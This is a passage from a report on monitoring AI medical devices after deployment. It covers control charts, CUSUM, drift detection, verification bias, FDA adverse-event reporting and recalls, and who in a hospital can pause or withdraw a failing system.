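| Inputs, such as missing values, scanner models and patients' ages | At once | A broken data feed, new equipment, patients outside the intended use |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | At once | A change in the patients, the software or the threshold |
| Staff responses, such as overrides and time taken to respond | Hours to days | Alerts that staff find useless, or growing over-reliance |
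| Confirmed diagnoses | Days to months | PPV, sensitivity and calibration |
| Patient outcomes, such as deaths and delays to treatment | Weeks to years | Whether patients are better off, though many other things affect this |

The first two signals catch simple faults, in which the system stops running or the data stop arriving. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built for its own use. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic emails about technical failures every day, look at trends every week and review each algorithm every year. For two of the algorithms, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of MR scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the clinic's computer systems had disconnected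 the algorithm, and the clinic retired it because another model already did the same job. Monitoring accuracy would not have revealed either fault, because there were no results to score.

Most of Mayo's algorithms outline organs or process images, and people review the output. The clinic's experience is therefore good evidence about data feeds but weaker evidence about catching wrong diagnoses.

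Hospitals should also record which patients the system is used on. If a tenth of the X-rays analyzed by adult software are of children, the hospital can identify this off-label use without needing any diagnoses, then block those X-rays or start a local validation. Mayo's alerts could catch such cases. They go off when a new scanner model appears or when a value falls outside the range seen before, and a two-year-old's age would be well outside the range for software tested on adults.

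Off-label use can also distort the other signals. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists off-label use among the sources of bias in monitoring. Its example is an algorithm for hospital inpatients that staff also run during outpatient visits, or too early in a hospital stay. The measured PPV could then fall even though nothing has changed for the intended patients, or a good result in the intended patients could hide a bad one in everyone else. Charting the two groups separately is safer.

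Use of a tool for a new purpose is harder to detect than use on a new kind of patient. If doctors begin to treat the absence of a triage alert as reassurance, the records look the same as before. Staff responses give some indirect evidence, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests watching for clusters of overrides, IT support tickets and changes in how long staff take to process the output. The Mayo team noticed a sudden jump in how often staff handled results from an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user who wanted kidney-stone results had been working through the wrong list, and results handled this way can enter the patient's record.

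In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight readers at two NHS trusts accepted the output of commercial chest X-ray software over ten sessions. Agreement did not change at one trust, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. No individual reader's trend was strong enough to rule out chance. Readers at the second trust may have begun accepting the output uncritically, or they may have learned when the software was right. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

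### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The best-known case of a sudden change in outputs comes from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compares its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of hospital patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that patient to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses complained about how many there were.

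Part of the rise in the percentage came from the smaller number of patients. If the hospitals had still had 953 alerts a day, the percentage would have risen to 14%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts could have led to an unsuitable response, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than a viral infection.

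Michigan's decision was reasonable even without an accuracy figure, because nurses could not act on that many alerts and a hospital in a crisis could not wait for a record review. But the number of alerts alone would not have shown whether the model still worked.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Performance varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is too large to be chance. Factories have used such rules, called statistical process control, for decades. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains that the method sets limits on the normal range to pick out "special-cause" variation, which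 has a specific origin.

The simplest tool is a control chart. The hospital plots a statistic each week or month and draws limits three standard deviations above and below its usual value. In the 24 hospitals with sepsis alerts, the daily share of patients flagged averaged 9.1% over the nine weeks up to the first COVID-19 patient. Given the weekly variation, the upper limit would have been about 10.3%. The following week the share reached 10.6%, so a chart would have given a warning before the total number of alerts rose.

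Control charts are much less sensitive to moderate changes when the number of cases is small. Suppose a system produces 100 alerts a month with a PPV of 25%, and the PPV then falls to 15%. The standard deviation of the monthly PPV is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the lower limit, set three standard deviations below 25%, is 12%. A typical month after the fall would have 15 correct alerts, which is within the limits, and only about one month in four would trigger an alarm.

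The chart is slow because it judges each month alone and forgets the previous one. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence instead. For every alert, the hospital adds a score that compares two explanations, a PPV of 15% and a PPV of 25%:

score for a correct alert = log(0.15 / 0.25) = −0.51

score for a false alert = log(0.85 / 0.75) = +0.13

False alerts raise the running total and correct ones lower it. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good performance cannot hide a later decline. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit, here 4.5.

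| | Correct alerts out of 100 | Change in the month | CUSUM at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month before the fall | 25 | −3.4 | 0 |
| First month after | 15 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second month after | 15 | +3.0 | 6.0, above the limit |

The CUSUM typically crosses the limit in the second month, whereas the control chart takes about four months on average. This comparison slightly favors the CUSUM, because with a limit of 4.5 it would give a false alarm every two or three years, while the control chart would give one only about once in 80 years. Raising the CUSUM's limit to about 8 would make its false alarms equally rare. It would still be faster than the control chart, taking until the third month.

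Both methods work poorly for small groups. If children receive five of the alerts each month, the same fall in PPV adds 0.15 a month to their CUSUM, which takes about 30 months to reach 4.5. The control chart never detects the fall, because with five alerts its lower limit is below zero. Patients outside the intended population are usually few, so monitoring is slowest for the people most likely to have a problem. A hospital that knows about such a group should test the system on past cases, or pool results with other hospitals, instead of waiting for a chart to detect a problem.

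In practice, analysts set the limits by simulation, because no simple formula gives the right value when patients differ in risk. Luis and colleagues monitored how often two commercial products reported each chest X-ray finding. They first calculated how likely the finding was for a patient of a given age and sex. Each CUSUM was designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the product would report the finding. To set its limit, they simulated 5,000 runs of a product whose behaviour had not changed and chose the value that only about 5% of those runs crossed.

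Four findings crossed a limit, including an apparent rise in reports of a mass in the centre of the chest. Some of these could easily be false alarms, because the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. The study was a simulation using old X-rays, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the team lost the input and output records from one of the two trusts before analysing them.

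### When diagnoses arrive late

Calculating PPV and sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses, which can take weeks. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took three to 14 days and an outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. A hospital that waits for confirmed diagnoses may therefore use a failing system for weeks before it sees a poor result.

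Kopanitsa looked for earlier signs of declining performance. All four systems performed worse over the course of the study, even though the systems themselves did not change. The table shows the AUROC and the calibration slope. The slope is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

| | Validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
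| Deterioration model, AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Deterioration model, slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis model, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis model, slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Imaging model, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Imaging model, slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened while the AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that charted only the AUROC would have noticed the problem months later. Kopanitsa presents this as a general pattern, but the imaging model does not fit it well. Its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1, so a hospital should chart both calibration and AUROC.

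Measuring calibration also requires diagnoses, so it involves the same delay, but the hospital can count missing and late inputs immediately. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse in months with more missing inputs, and this link was much stronger than the link with changes in patient demographics. In the two acute-care models, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that nurses had not yet completed. A model predicting without the latest blood pressure could well become less reliable. But these are correlations from a single organisation, where many things were changing gradually over the same months, and a model could fail even with every input present.

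### Drift detection

Out-of-distribution checks, like the one Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested, examine one patient at a time. Drift detectors extend the same idea to batches of patients, comparing a recent batch with an earlier one and estimating how likely such a difference would be by chance.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested data drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. An autoencoder reduced each image to 512 numbers, and a classifier added its scores for 14 findings. The researchers measured the distance between two batches of images, then shuffled the images between the batches many times to see how often chance alone produced a distance as large.

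When COVID-19 arrived, the combined detector raised an alarm after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC stayed almost flat. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. That is true, but it leaves open whether the change did any harm. The classifier may have worked well on the new patients, or the AUROC may have been too coarse to show a problem, since it was averaged over 14 findings and relied on labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. In the paper's other experiments, figures for single findings changed more than the averages did, but they were also very noisy.

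The detectors needed many images. The researchers simulated gradual change by replacing part of a batch with images from one type of patient. With batches of 4,000 images, the detector flagged an increase in men only when 40% of the batch had been replaced. With 500 images, it never did, even at 50%. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers could not explain. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. A hospital whose patients are gradually getting older could therefore go a long time without a warning.

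An alarm does not prove that the system has become less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this experimentally in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. A neural network turns an image into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer converts them into scores. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in that last layer. The researchers made only such changes, so every score, and therefore every patient's result, stayed the same. A detector that monitored the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that monitored the scores raised none.

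The researchers also tested two classifiers on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The detector that monitored the classifiers' internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for the one that monitored their scores. However, the first detector was no use for predicting how much the Brier score would worsen, and changes in the scores predicted that better. The first detector was better at predicting losses in AUROC, so neither is best for every purpose. Both classifiers had fallen short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, but two better ones gave the same result in the experiment with unchanged scores.

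A hospital should investigate each drift alarm, starting with the scanner settings and the data feed. Switching a system off after every alarm would deprive patients of a tool that may be working well.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy itself before the diagnoses arrive. The simplest uses the system's own predictions. If 100 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 30%, about 30 of them should have the disease, so the estimated PPV is 30%. This works only if the system is still calibrated, and calibration is one of the first things to go wrong. If the system has begun to overestimate these patients' risk, the estimated PPV will be too high by the same amount.

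A second method trains another model to predict which cases the system gets wrong. It assumes that the signs of an error stay the same after deployment. Badea and colleagues built two such models, which explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. The researchers describe their version as weak, so it is not a fair test of the method.

A third kind of monitor estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an "Ensemble Monitoring Model" that warns clinicians in real time when they should have low confidence in a brain-bleed detector's result. Like the other methods, this one would miss a wrong prediction if its estimated uncertainty was low.

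All these estimates rely on a signal that normally accompanies errors. They fail when the two stop occurring together, and a change in the patients can produce errors without the signal or the signal without errors. For example, none of these estimates could have detected the lower death rate among familiar-looking patients at one hospital in the Dutch heart-valve study.

Dolin and colleagues propose using one statistical test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has dropped, with the second designed to need as few confirmed diagnoses as possible. This seems the most sensible way to divide the work. A hospital can monitor inexpensive signals all the time and use them to help decide when to pay for expert review, but they cannot replace that review.

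### Missed cases that nobody checks

Doctors investigate patients whom the system flags, but they may send the others home without a definitive test, so some cases are never diagnosed. Leaving these cases out distorts estimates of the system's sensitivity, which statisticians call verification bias. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients and 25 of those 100 have the disease. Of the 900 unflagged patients, 15 also have it, but only three come back and get a diagnosis. The sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records is 25 of 28, or 89%, but the true figure is 25 of 40, or 63%.

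Monitoring is hardest when no doctor looks at the negative results. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British review, discusses software that would report normal X-rays on its own, which removes the usual comparison between the software and a radiologist. The review suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. It argues that incident reports would probably not be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

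Random checks of unflagged cases work, but they need to be large. If radiologists re-read 300 of the 900 unflagged cases in the example, they would expect to find five missed patients. The true number among all 900 could then plausibly be between 7 and 31, which puts the sensitivity between 45% and 78%. That range is narrow enough to show that the 89% figure was wrong, but too wide to measure a small decline. Hospitals can get a more precise estimate from the same number of re-reads by checking a larger share of the cases just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as they account for the uneven sampling when they calculate sensitivity.

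Where radiologists do read every image, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, accepts the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the truth. This is practical, but the radiologist has usually seen the software's answer. If radiologists come to accept the software's output more readily, as they may have done at one of the NHS trusts, its measured accuracy will rise even though the software has not improved. Having a second radiologist read a sample without seeing the output would avoid this.

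The sample also has to reflect changes in the patient population. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks the same mix of men and women every month. If 8% of a system's alerts are false in men and 20% in women, a hospital that always checks 90 men and 10 women will measure a false-alert rate of 9.2%. If the patient population changes until 90% are women, the true rate will be 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2%.

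### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

If an alert leads to treatment that works, the predicted event does not happen and the alert counts as false. Suppose 100 flagged patients include 40 who would deteriorate without extra treatment. The PPV in a silent trial would be 40%. When the hospital switches the alerts on, doctors treat 80 of the 100 patients and the treatment prevents half of the events, which lowers the measured PPV.

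| | Silent trial | Alerts on, doctors treat 80 | Later, doctors treat 20 and the system is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate untreated | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Events among treated patients | – | 16 | 3 |
| Events among untreated patients | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 24% | 27% |

In the second column, the system performs as well as before, but a control chart would raise an alarm. In the third, the system has become worse, but its measured PPV has risen because doctors have lost trust in it and now treat fewer of the patients it flags. A hospital that relied on measured PPV would make the wrong decision in both cases.

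Counting only untreated patients gives the correct rates in this example, 40% in the second column (8 of 20 deteriorated) and 30% in the third (24 of 80), but only because the doctors chose whom to treat without regard to how ill the patients really were. Real doctors treat the sickest first, so the untreated patients are healthier than average.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) worked out when a hospital can safely monitor an algorithm using data from untreated patients. Overall measures such as the AUROC are misleading because the untreated group contains few high-risk patients. The hospital should instead use a CUSUM to compare predicted and observed risk among untreated patients with similar predictions, which is valid under either of two conditions.

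- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded factors, the decision to treat has nothing to do with what would have happened without treatment.
- Doctors do use information that is not in the records, but the bias this causes stays the same over time.

The second condition is weaker and more realistic. Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 30% do have a 30% risk, but only 20% of the untreated ones deteriorate because doctors treat the sickest. If that ten-point difference stays constant, a rise from 20% to 30% among untreated patients means the risk for the whole group has also risen by ten points. The hospital can detect a change in the true risk this way, although it cannot measure the risk itself.

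The condition would fail if doctors began to distrust the system and relied more on their own judgement, which is most likely when the system is failing. In one simulation of this situation, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues think the loss of trust and the decline are unlikely to coincide exactly, but the danger seems real, since doctors at the bedside may notice a problem before it shows on a monitoring chart.

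When doctors trust a system too much, a decline in its accuracy can also take longer to detect. The same researchers simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the system became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, the CUSUM took much longer to react, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. One solution is to withhold the system's recommendations for a random selection of patients where that is ethical. Withholding would be hard to defend for a sepsis alert that saves lives, but easier for a reminder to book a follow-up appointment.

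Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues compares several ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. One monitoring method weights the patients. A patient who had a 10% chance of going without an appointment, and did go without one, counts ten times, to represent the similar patients who had one. Weighting requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment, which becomes less likely as the model gets more accurate, because doctors follow it more closely. The hospital must also spend some time learning how its doctors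 decide before monitoring can start.

Another option is to check whether the predictions are too extreme in any subgroup, for instance whether 90% of patients given a 90% risk of returning do return. In ordinary care, this requires the first of the two conditions above but no weights. In the simulations, it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that accounted for treatment. Simply charting the measured PPV and its counterpart for unflagged patients detected problems fastest when the model became inaccurate for everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the PPV, but it was one of the slowest methods in other cases.

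Assigning appointments at random removes the effect of doctors' choices, but it sped up detection only in some situations. The researchers therefore favour the check for extreme predictions, using data from ordinary care. Its main drawback is that alarms are hard to interpret, since one may mean that the model was never well calibrated in some small group. These rankings come from simulated patients, so a hospital would need to repeat the simulations with figures that resemble its own.

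### What should trigger a retest

A retest repeats the local validation on recent patients, with diagnoses that experts have checked. The following events justify one:

- The PPV, sensitivity or calibration crosses a limit on a control chart or CUSUM.
- The maker updates the software, or the hospital changes the threshold.
- The hospital buys a new scanner, or changes a laboratory test, an imaging protocol or its record system.
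- Staff begin to use the system on a new group, on a new ward or for a new purpose.
- The share of patients flagged changes and nobody can explain why.
- More inputs are missing or late.
- A new disease or treatment appears.
- Overrides cluster in one group of patients, or a serious incident occurs.
- A fixed period, such as a year, has passed without any of these.

The radiology societies suggest recording what the inputs look like when the hospital accepts a system, so that later inputs can be compared with them. The yearly retest, the last item on the list, is necessary because every signal misses some problems. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that stable overall accuracy can hide poor performance in an ethnic group. A group too small to affect the average is also too small to trigger most alarms, so the retest should include extra cases from such groups.

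Kore and colleagues suggest retesting a model's accuracy after drift when diagnoses are slow or expensive to obtain. When software extracts the diagnoses from reports, someone should also check that software after drift. If diagnoses are prompt and reliable and performance is steady, drift alone is not a safety reason to act.

The right repair depends on the cause of the problem. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarises work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which mistaking a change in the images for a change in disease prevalence led to the wrong recalibration and made predictions worse. The same review cites a study of seven hospitals in which updating a model after a drift alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 during COVID-19. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the old model must have scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing, so few hospitals should expect a gain of that size.

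Retraining a model after every alarm can make it lose what it learned from earlier patients, and each new version needs testing. Someone also needs the authority to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford that covers whether a system is running properly, how accurate it is and what effect it has, and ties the results to decisions to update, modify or retire it. Without that link, a hospital can monitor a failing system well and still keep using it.

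## Reporting harm and stopping a failing system

A hospital that suspects a system of harming patients can stop using it. Other hospitals with the same product find out only if someone reports the problem and a regulator or the maker sees a pattern in the reports. In the United States, these reports go to the FDA, whose reporting system dates from when medical devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants.

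### One missed pneumonia, from the ward to the FDA

Suppose an emergency department runs chest X-ray software intended for adults on the X-ray of a two-year-old with a cough. The software marks nothing, a junior doctor sends the child home, and the child returns two days later with severe pneumonia.

Someone on the ward has to connect the second visit with the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) gives general reasons why harm from devices goes unreported: staff don't recognise that a device played a part, don't know how to report it, or work in a culture where reporting is rare. The software's part in a missed pneumonia is especially easy to overlook, because doctors miss pneumonia too and nothing visibly broke.

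The hospital then has to decide whether it must report the event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American rules. Makers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain events, chiefly deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Makers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. User error counts as a possible cause, so running adult software on a child does not remove the duty to report. But if the child recovers after a few days of treatment, the hospital may conclude that the injury was not serious enough to report.

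If a report reaches the maker, its engineers may find that the software ran normally and that the manual limits its use to adults. Something similar happened with a consumer ECG device that detects irregular heart rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks. The FDA has five reports of people who got a "normal sinus rhythm" result during a heart attack, and one of them delayed going to hospital because of it. The maker attributed the events to use error. The device had worked as designed, but people had used it for a purpose nobody had tested, and calling that user error gives the maker little reason to change the design.

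The FDA would probably receive a single report of a use error, with no record of where it happened. The report would not show that a dozen other hospitals run the same software on children.

### What the FDA's database holds

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues looked up 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The table compares how often basic facts were missing from those reports and from reports on medical devices in general.

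| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper's printed counts give 65% for the second row, not 73%.) The missing locations are mostly a weakness of MAUDE as a whole, but they matter more for AI because its accuracy depends on where and on whom a hospital uses it.

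A machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose meter with a phone app (275) together account for 63% of the reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous products. Some of the glucose meter reports describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and a conscientious maker may report more. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the number of reports.

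The event types are unreliable too. Reporters classed 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, but according to both death reports, the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, classed as an injury, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care, and the company traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues consider the injury label wrong, but it seems defensible because the rules count user error as a possible cause and the wrong result reached the patient's doctors either way.

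Few reports can be linked to the AI itself. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. In an earlier set of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, 28 (11%) involved a problem in the device's own processing, while 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly with mechanical faults. These shares are rough, because the problems counted can include ordinary software bugs as well as wrong predictions, and wrong predictions can go unrecognised.

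According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 16% of the 266 reports described actual harm. Ten of the 18 reports about how people used a device involved harm, compared with 33 of the other 248. Misuse may well be more dangerous than a malfunctioning device, but the difference could also arise because people seldom report misuse unless somebody gets hurt.

Even finding the right reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that device classifications have no codes for AI, so people had to screen reports by hand, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace them. Totals therefore depend on which devices a team looks for. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 reports, about half as many as Babic and colleagues.

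Reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, rose after its maker added AI in 2021, but the rise proves little about whether the AI caused harm. Reuters found eight reports from the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured, and two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. The increase is too large to be explained by the longer period alone, but surgeons may also have used the system much more often, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Settling the question would require the number of operations before and after the change, and the recordings from the operations that went wrong.

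### Why a wrong answer rarely looks like a malfunction

Babic and colleagues point out that if a device puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction. One in five such patients should be healthy. The fault appears only across a group of patients. If the device puts the chance at 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but none of the 70 healthy patients would prove it individually.

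The same is true of missed diagnoses in children. Suppose software misses 10% of pneumonias in adults but a third in young children. A hospital that sees six children with pneumonia in a winter might find that the software missed two. Even if the true miss rate were 10%, two or more misses would occur in 11% of such winters, so the hospital has no strong reason for suspicion. If 20 hospitals had the same experience, the software would have missed 40 of 120 children instead of the expected 12, which chance could not explain. The FDA could see this only if the hospitals reported all 40 misses and the 80 pneumonias that the software found, but MAUDE collects only individual failures.

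No one has to report that a device is useless, either. If doctors in an emergency department find a triage tool unhelpful, they will probably ignore it, and neither the maker nor the FDA will hear about it.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes in a device's training data or in the conditions of its use. Makers would also check performance in different groups and compare the results of similar patients. This approach would suit AI much better than reports of single events. But a maker can report only the changes it knows about, and it won't know that a hospital has begun to use software meant for adults on children unless the hospital tells it or it can see this in the software's logs.

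### What recalls show

A recall is a stronger signal than a report, because the maker has accepted that something needs correcting. Many recalls end with a software fix, without hospitals returning the product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

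Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices that reached the market through the 510(k) route. About 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, and about 92% had none after five years. The early timing of the recalls suggests that clearance misses some faults that ordinary use soon exposes.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. If makers recalled 4% of validated devices, that would mean a recall rate of about 10% for the others. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company, but not for whether a product includes hardware, which can break in ways that software can't.

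*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accounted for hardware. Of the 903 devices studied, makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone. Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one (7.8% against 2.6%). In the full model, a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it lacked a clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The gap shrank partly because the model adjusts for hardware and other differences, and partly because it is designed to shrink uncertain effects towards zero. The link between missing validation and recalls is therefore plausible, but weaker than the odds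 ratio of 2.8 suggests.

Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 28% of the devices with a notice but no MAUDE report, compared with 2.7% of devices with neither. An American hospital could benefit from checking the European notices, but they may not give an early warning, because the analysis does not separate notices that came before a recall from those that announced it.

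Neither study counted how many recalls followed a failure outside the intended population. A product that works well in adults and badly in children may never need a recall, because the maker never claimed it worked in children.

### Newer schemes and what they could detect

In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). By November it had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A network devoted to such errors can ask for details that MAUDE lacks, such as the software version and the patient's age. It could catch a striking failure that happens at several hospitals, such as a normal thymus flagged as disease. It would not reliably measure how often the failure happens because, like MAUDE, it depends on people noticing errors and choosing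 to report them.

The FDA contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December could fill that gap. Hospitals across the country will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). With data on correct results as well as failures, ECRI could compare hospitals and find groups in which a device does badly. If most of the hospitals that volunteer are large teaching hospitals with plenty of specialists, the results will be of little use for judging how a device performs in a rural clinic.

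The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has drafted advice for makers on managing a device from planning to retirement. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) recommends logging inputs, outputs, software versions and users' actions. It also recommends setting performance limits for particular groups and investigating when a device crosses them. For generative AI and similar systems, it suggests watching for use beyond the intended purpose. The logs could show a maker how often hospitals use its software for adults on children, which no incident report would reveal. According to the draft, makers bear the legal responsibility but may depend on hospitals for much of the data. Each country decides what to adopt, because the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

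Accreditation applies to hospitals rather than to the makers of AI systems. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published recommendations on AI, including monitoring and confidential sharing of safety problems. An inspector is unlikely to discover that a particular product misses fractures in toddlers, but can check whether the hospital looks for such failures, keeps a list of its AI systems and has named someone to act on an alarm.

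Time-limited adoption sets a deadline for reviewing a technology. NICE, which advises the NHS in England, can recommend a technology for a set period while hospitals collect the missing evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest an American equivalent, in which a clearance lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. This would catch slow failures and unproven benefits that produce no incident. It works only if the regulator is willing to let a popular product's clearance lapse and the required data include the patient groups missing from the original test.

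### Where FDA policy stands

The FDA has few binding rules written for AI devices already in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure their performance in practice. Its main guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise this guidance and write draft advice on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and, unlike a regulation, does not bind makers.

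Revised guidance from early 2026 leaves some decision-support software outside the FDA's active oversight, mainly tools whose reasoning a clinician can check. If such a tool fails, there may be no device report or recall, so the hospital may be the only organisation able to notice.

The FDA also has fewer people to read the reports. Reuters reports that the agency's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging had about 40 scientists in early 2025, and that about 15 of them left or lost their jobs in that year's cuts. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same standards as before and is still recruiting.

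### Who can switch a system off

Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, advises hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a system. Health Data Management separates the decision to override the system at once, the decision to suspend it across a unit, and the decision to bring it back. Each of them needs a named person and a suitable standard of evidence. One reasonable division is:

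| Decision | Who makes it | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the output for one patient | Any clinician | Doubt about the result, or a patient unlike those in the tests |
| Pause the system on a ward or for one group | The senior clinician on duty | A serious incident with a plausible link, a broken data feed, or more alerts than staff can handle |
| Withdraw it from the hospital | A clinical safety lead or committee | A review of records or a failed retest |
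| Restart it | The same lead or committee, with the ward's agreement | A known cause and a repair that has passed a test |

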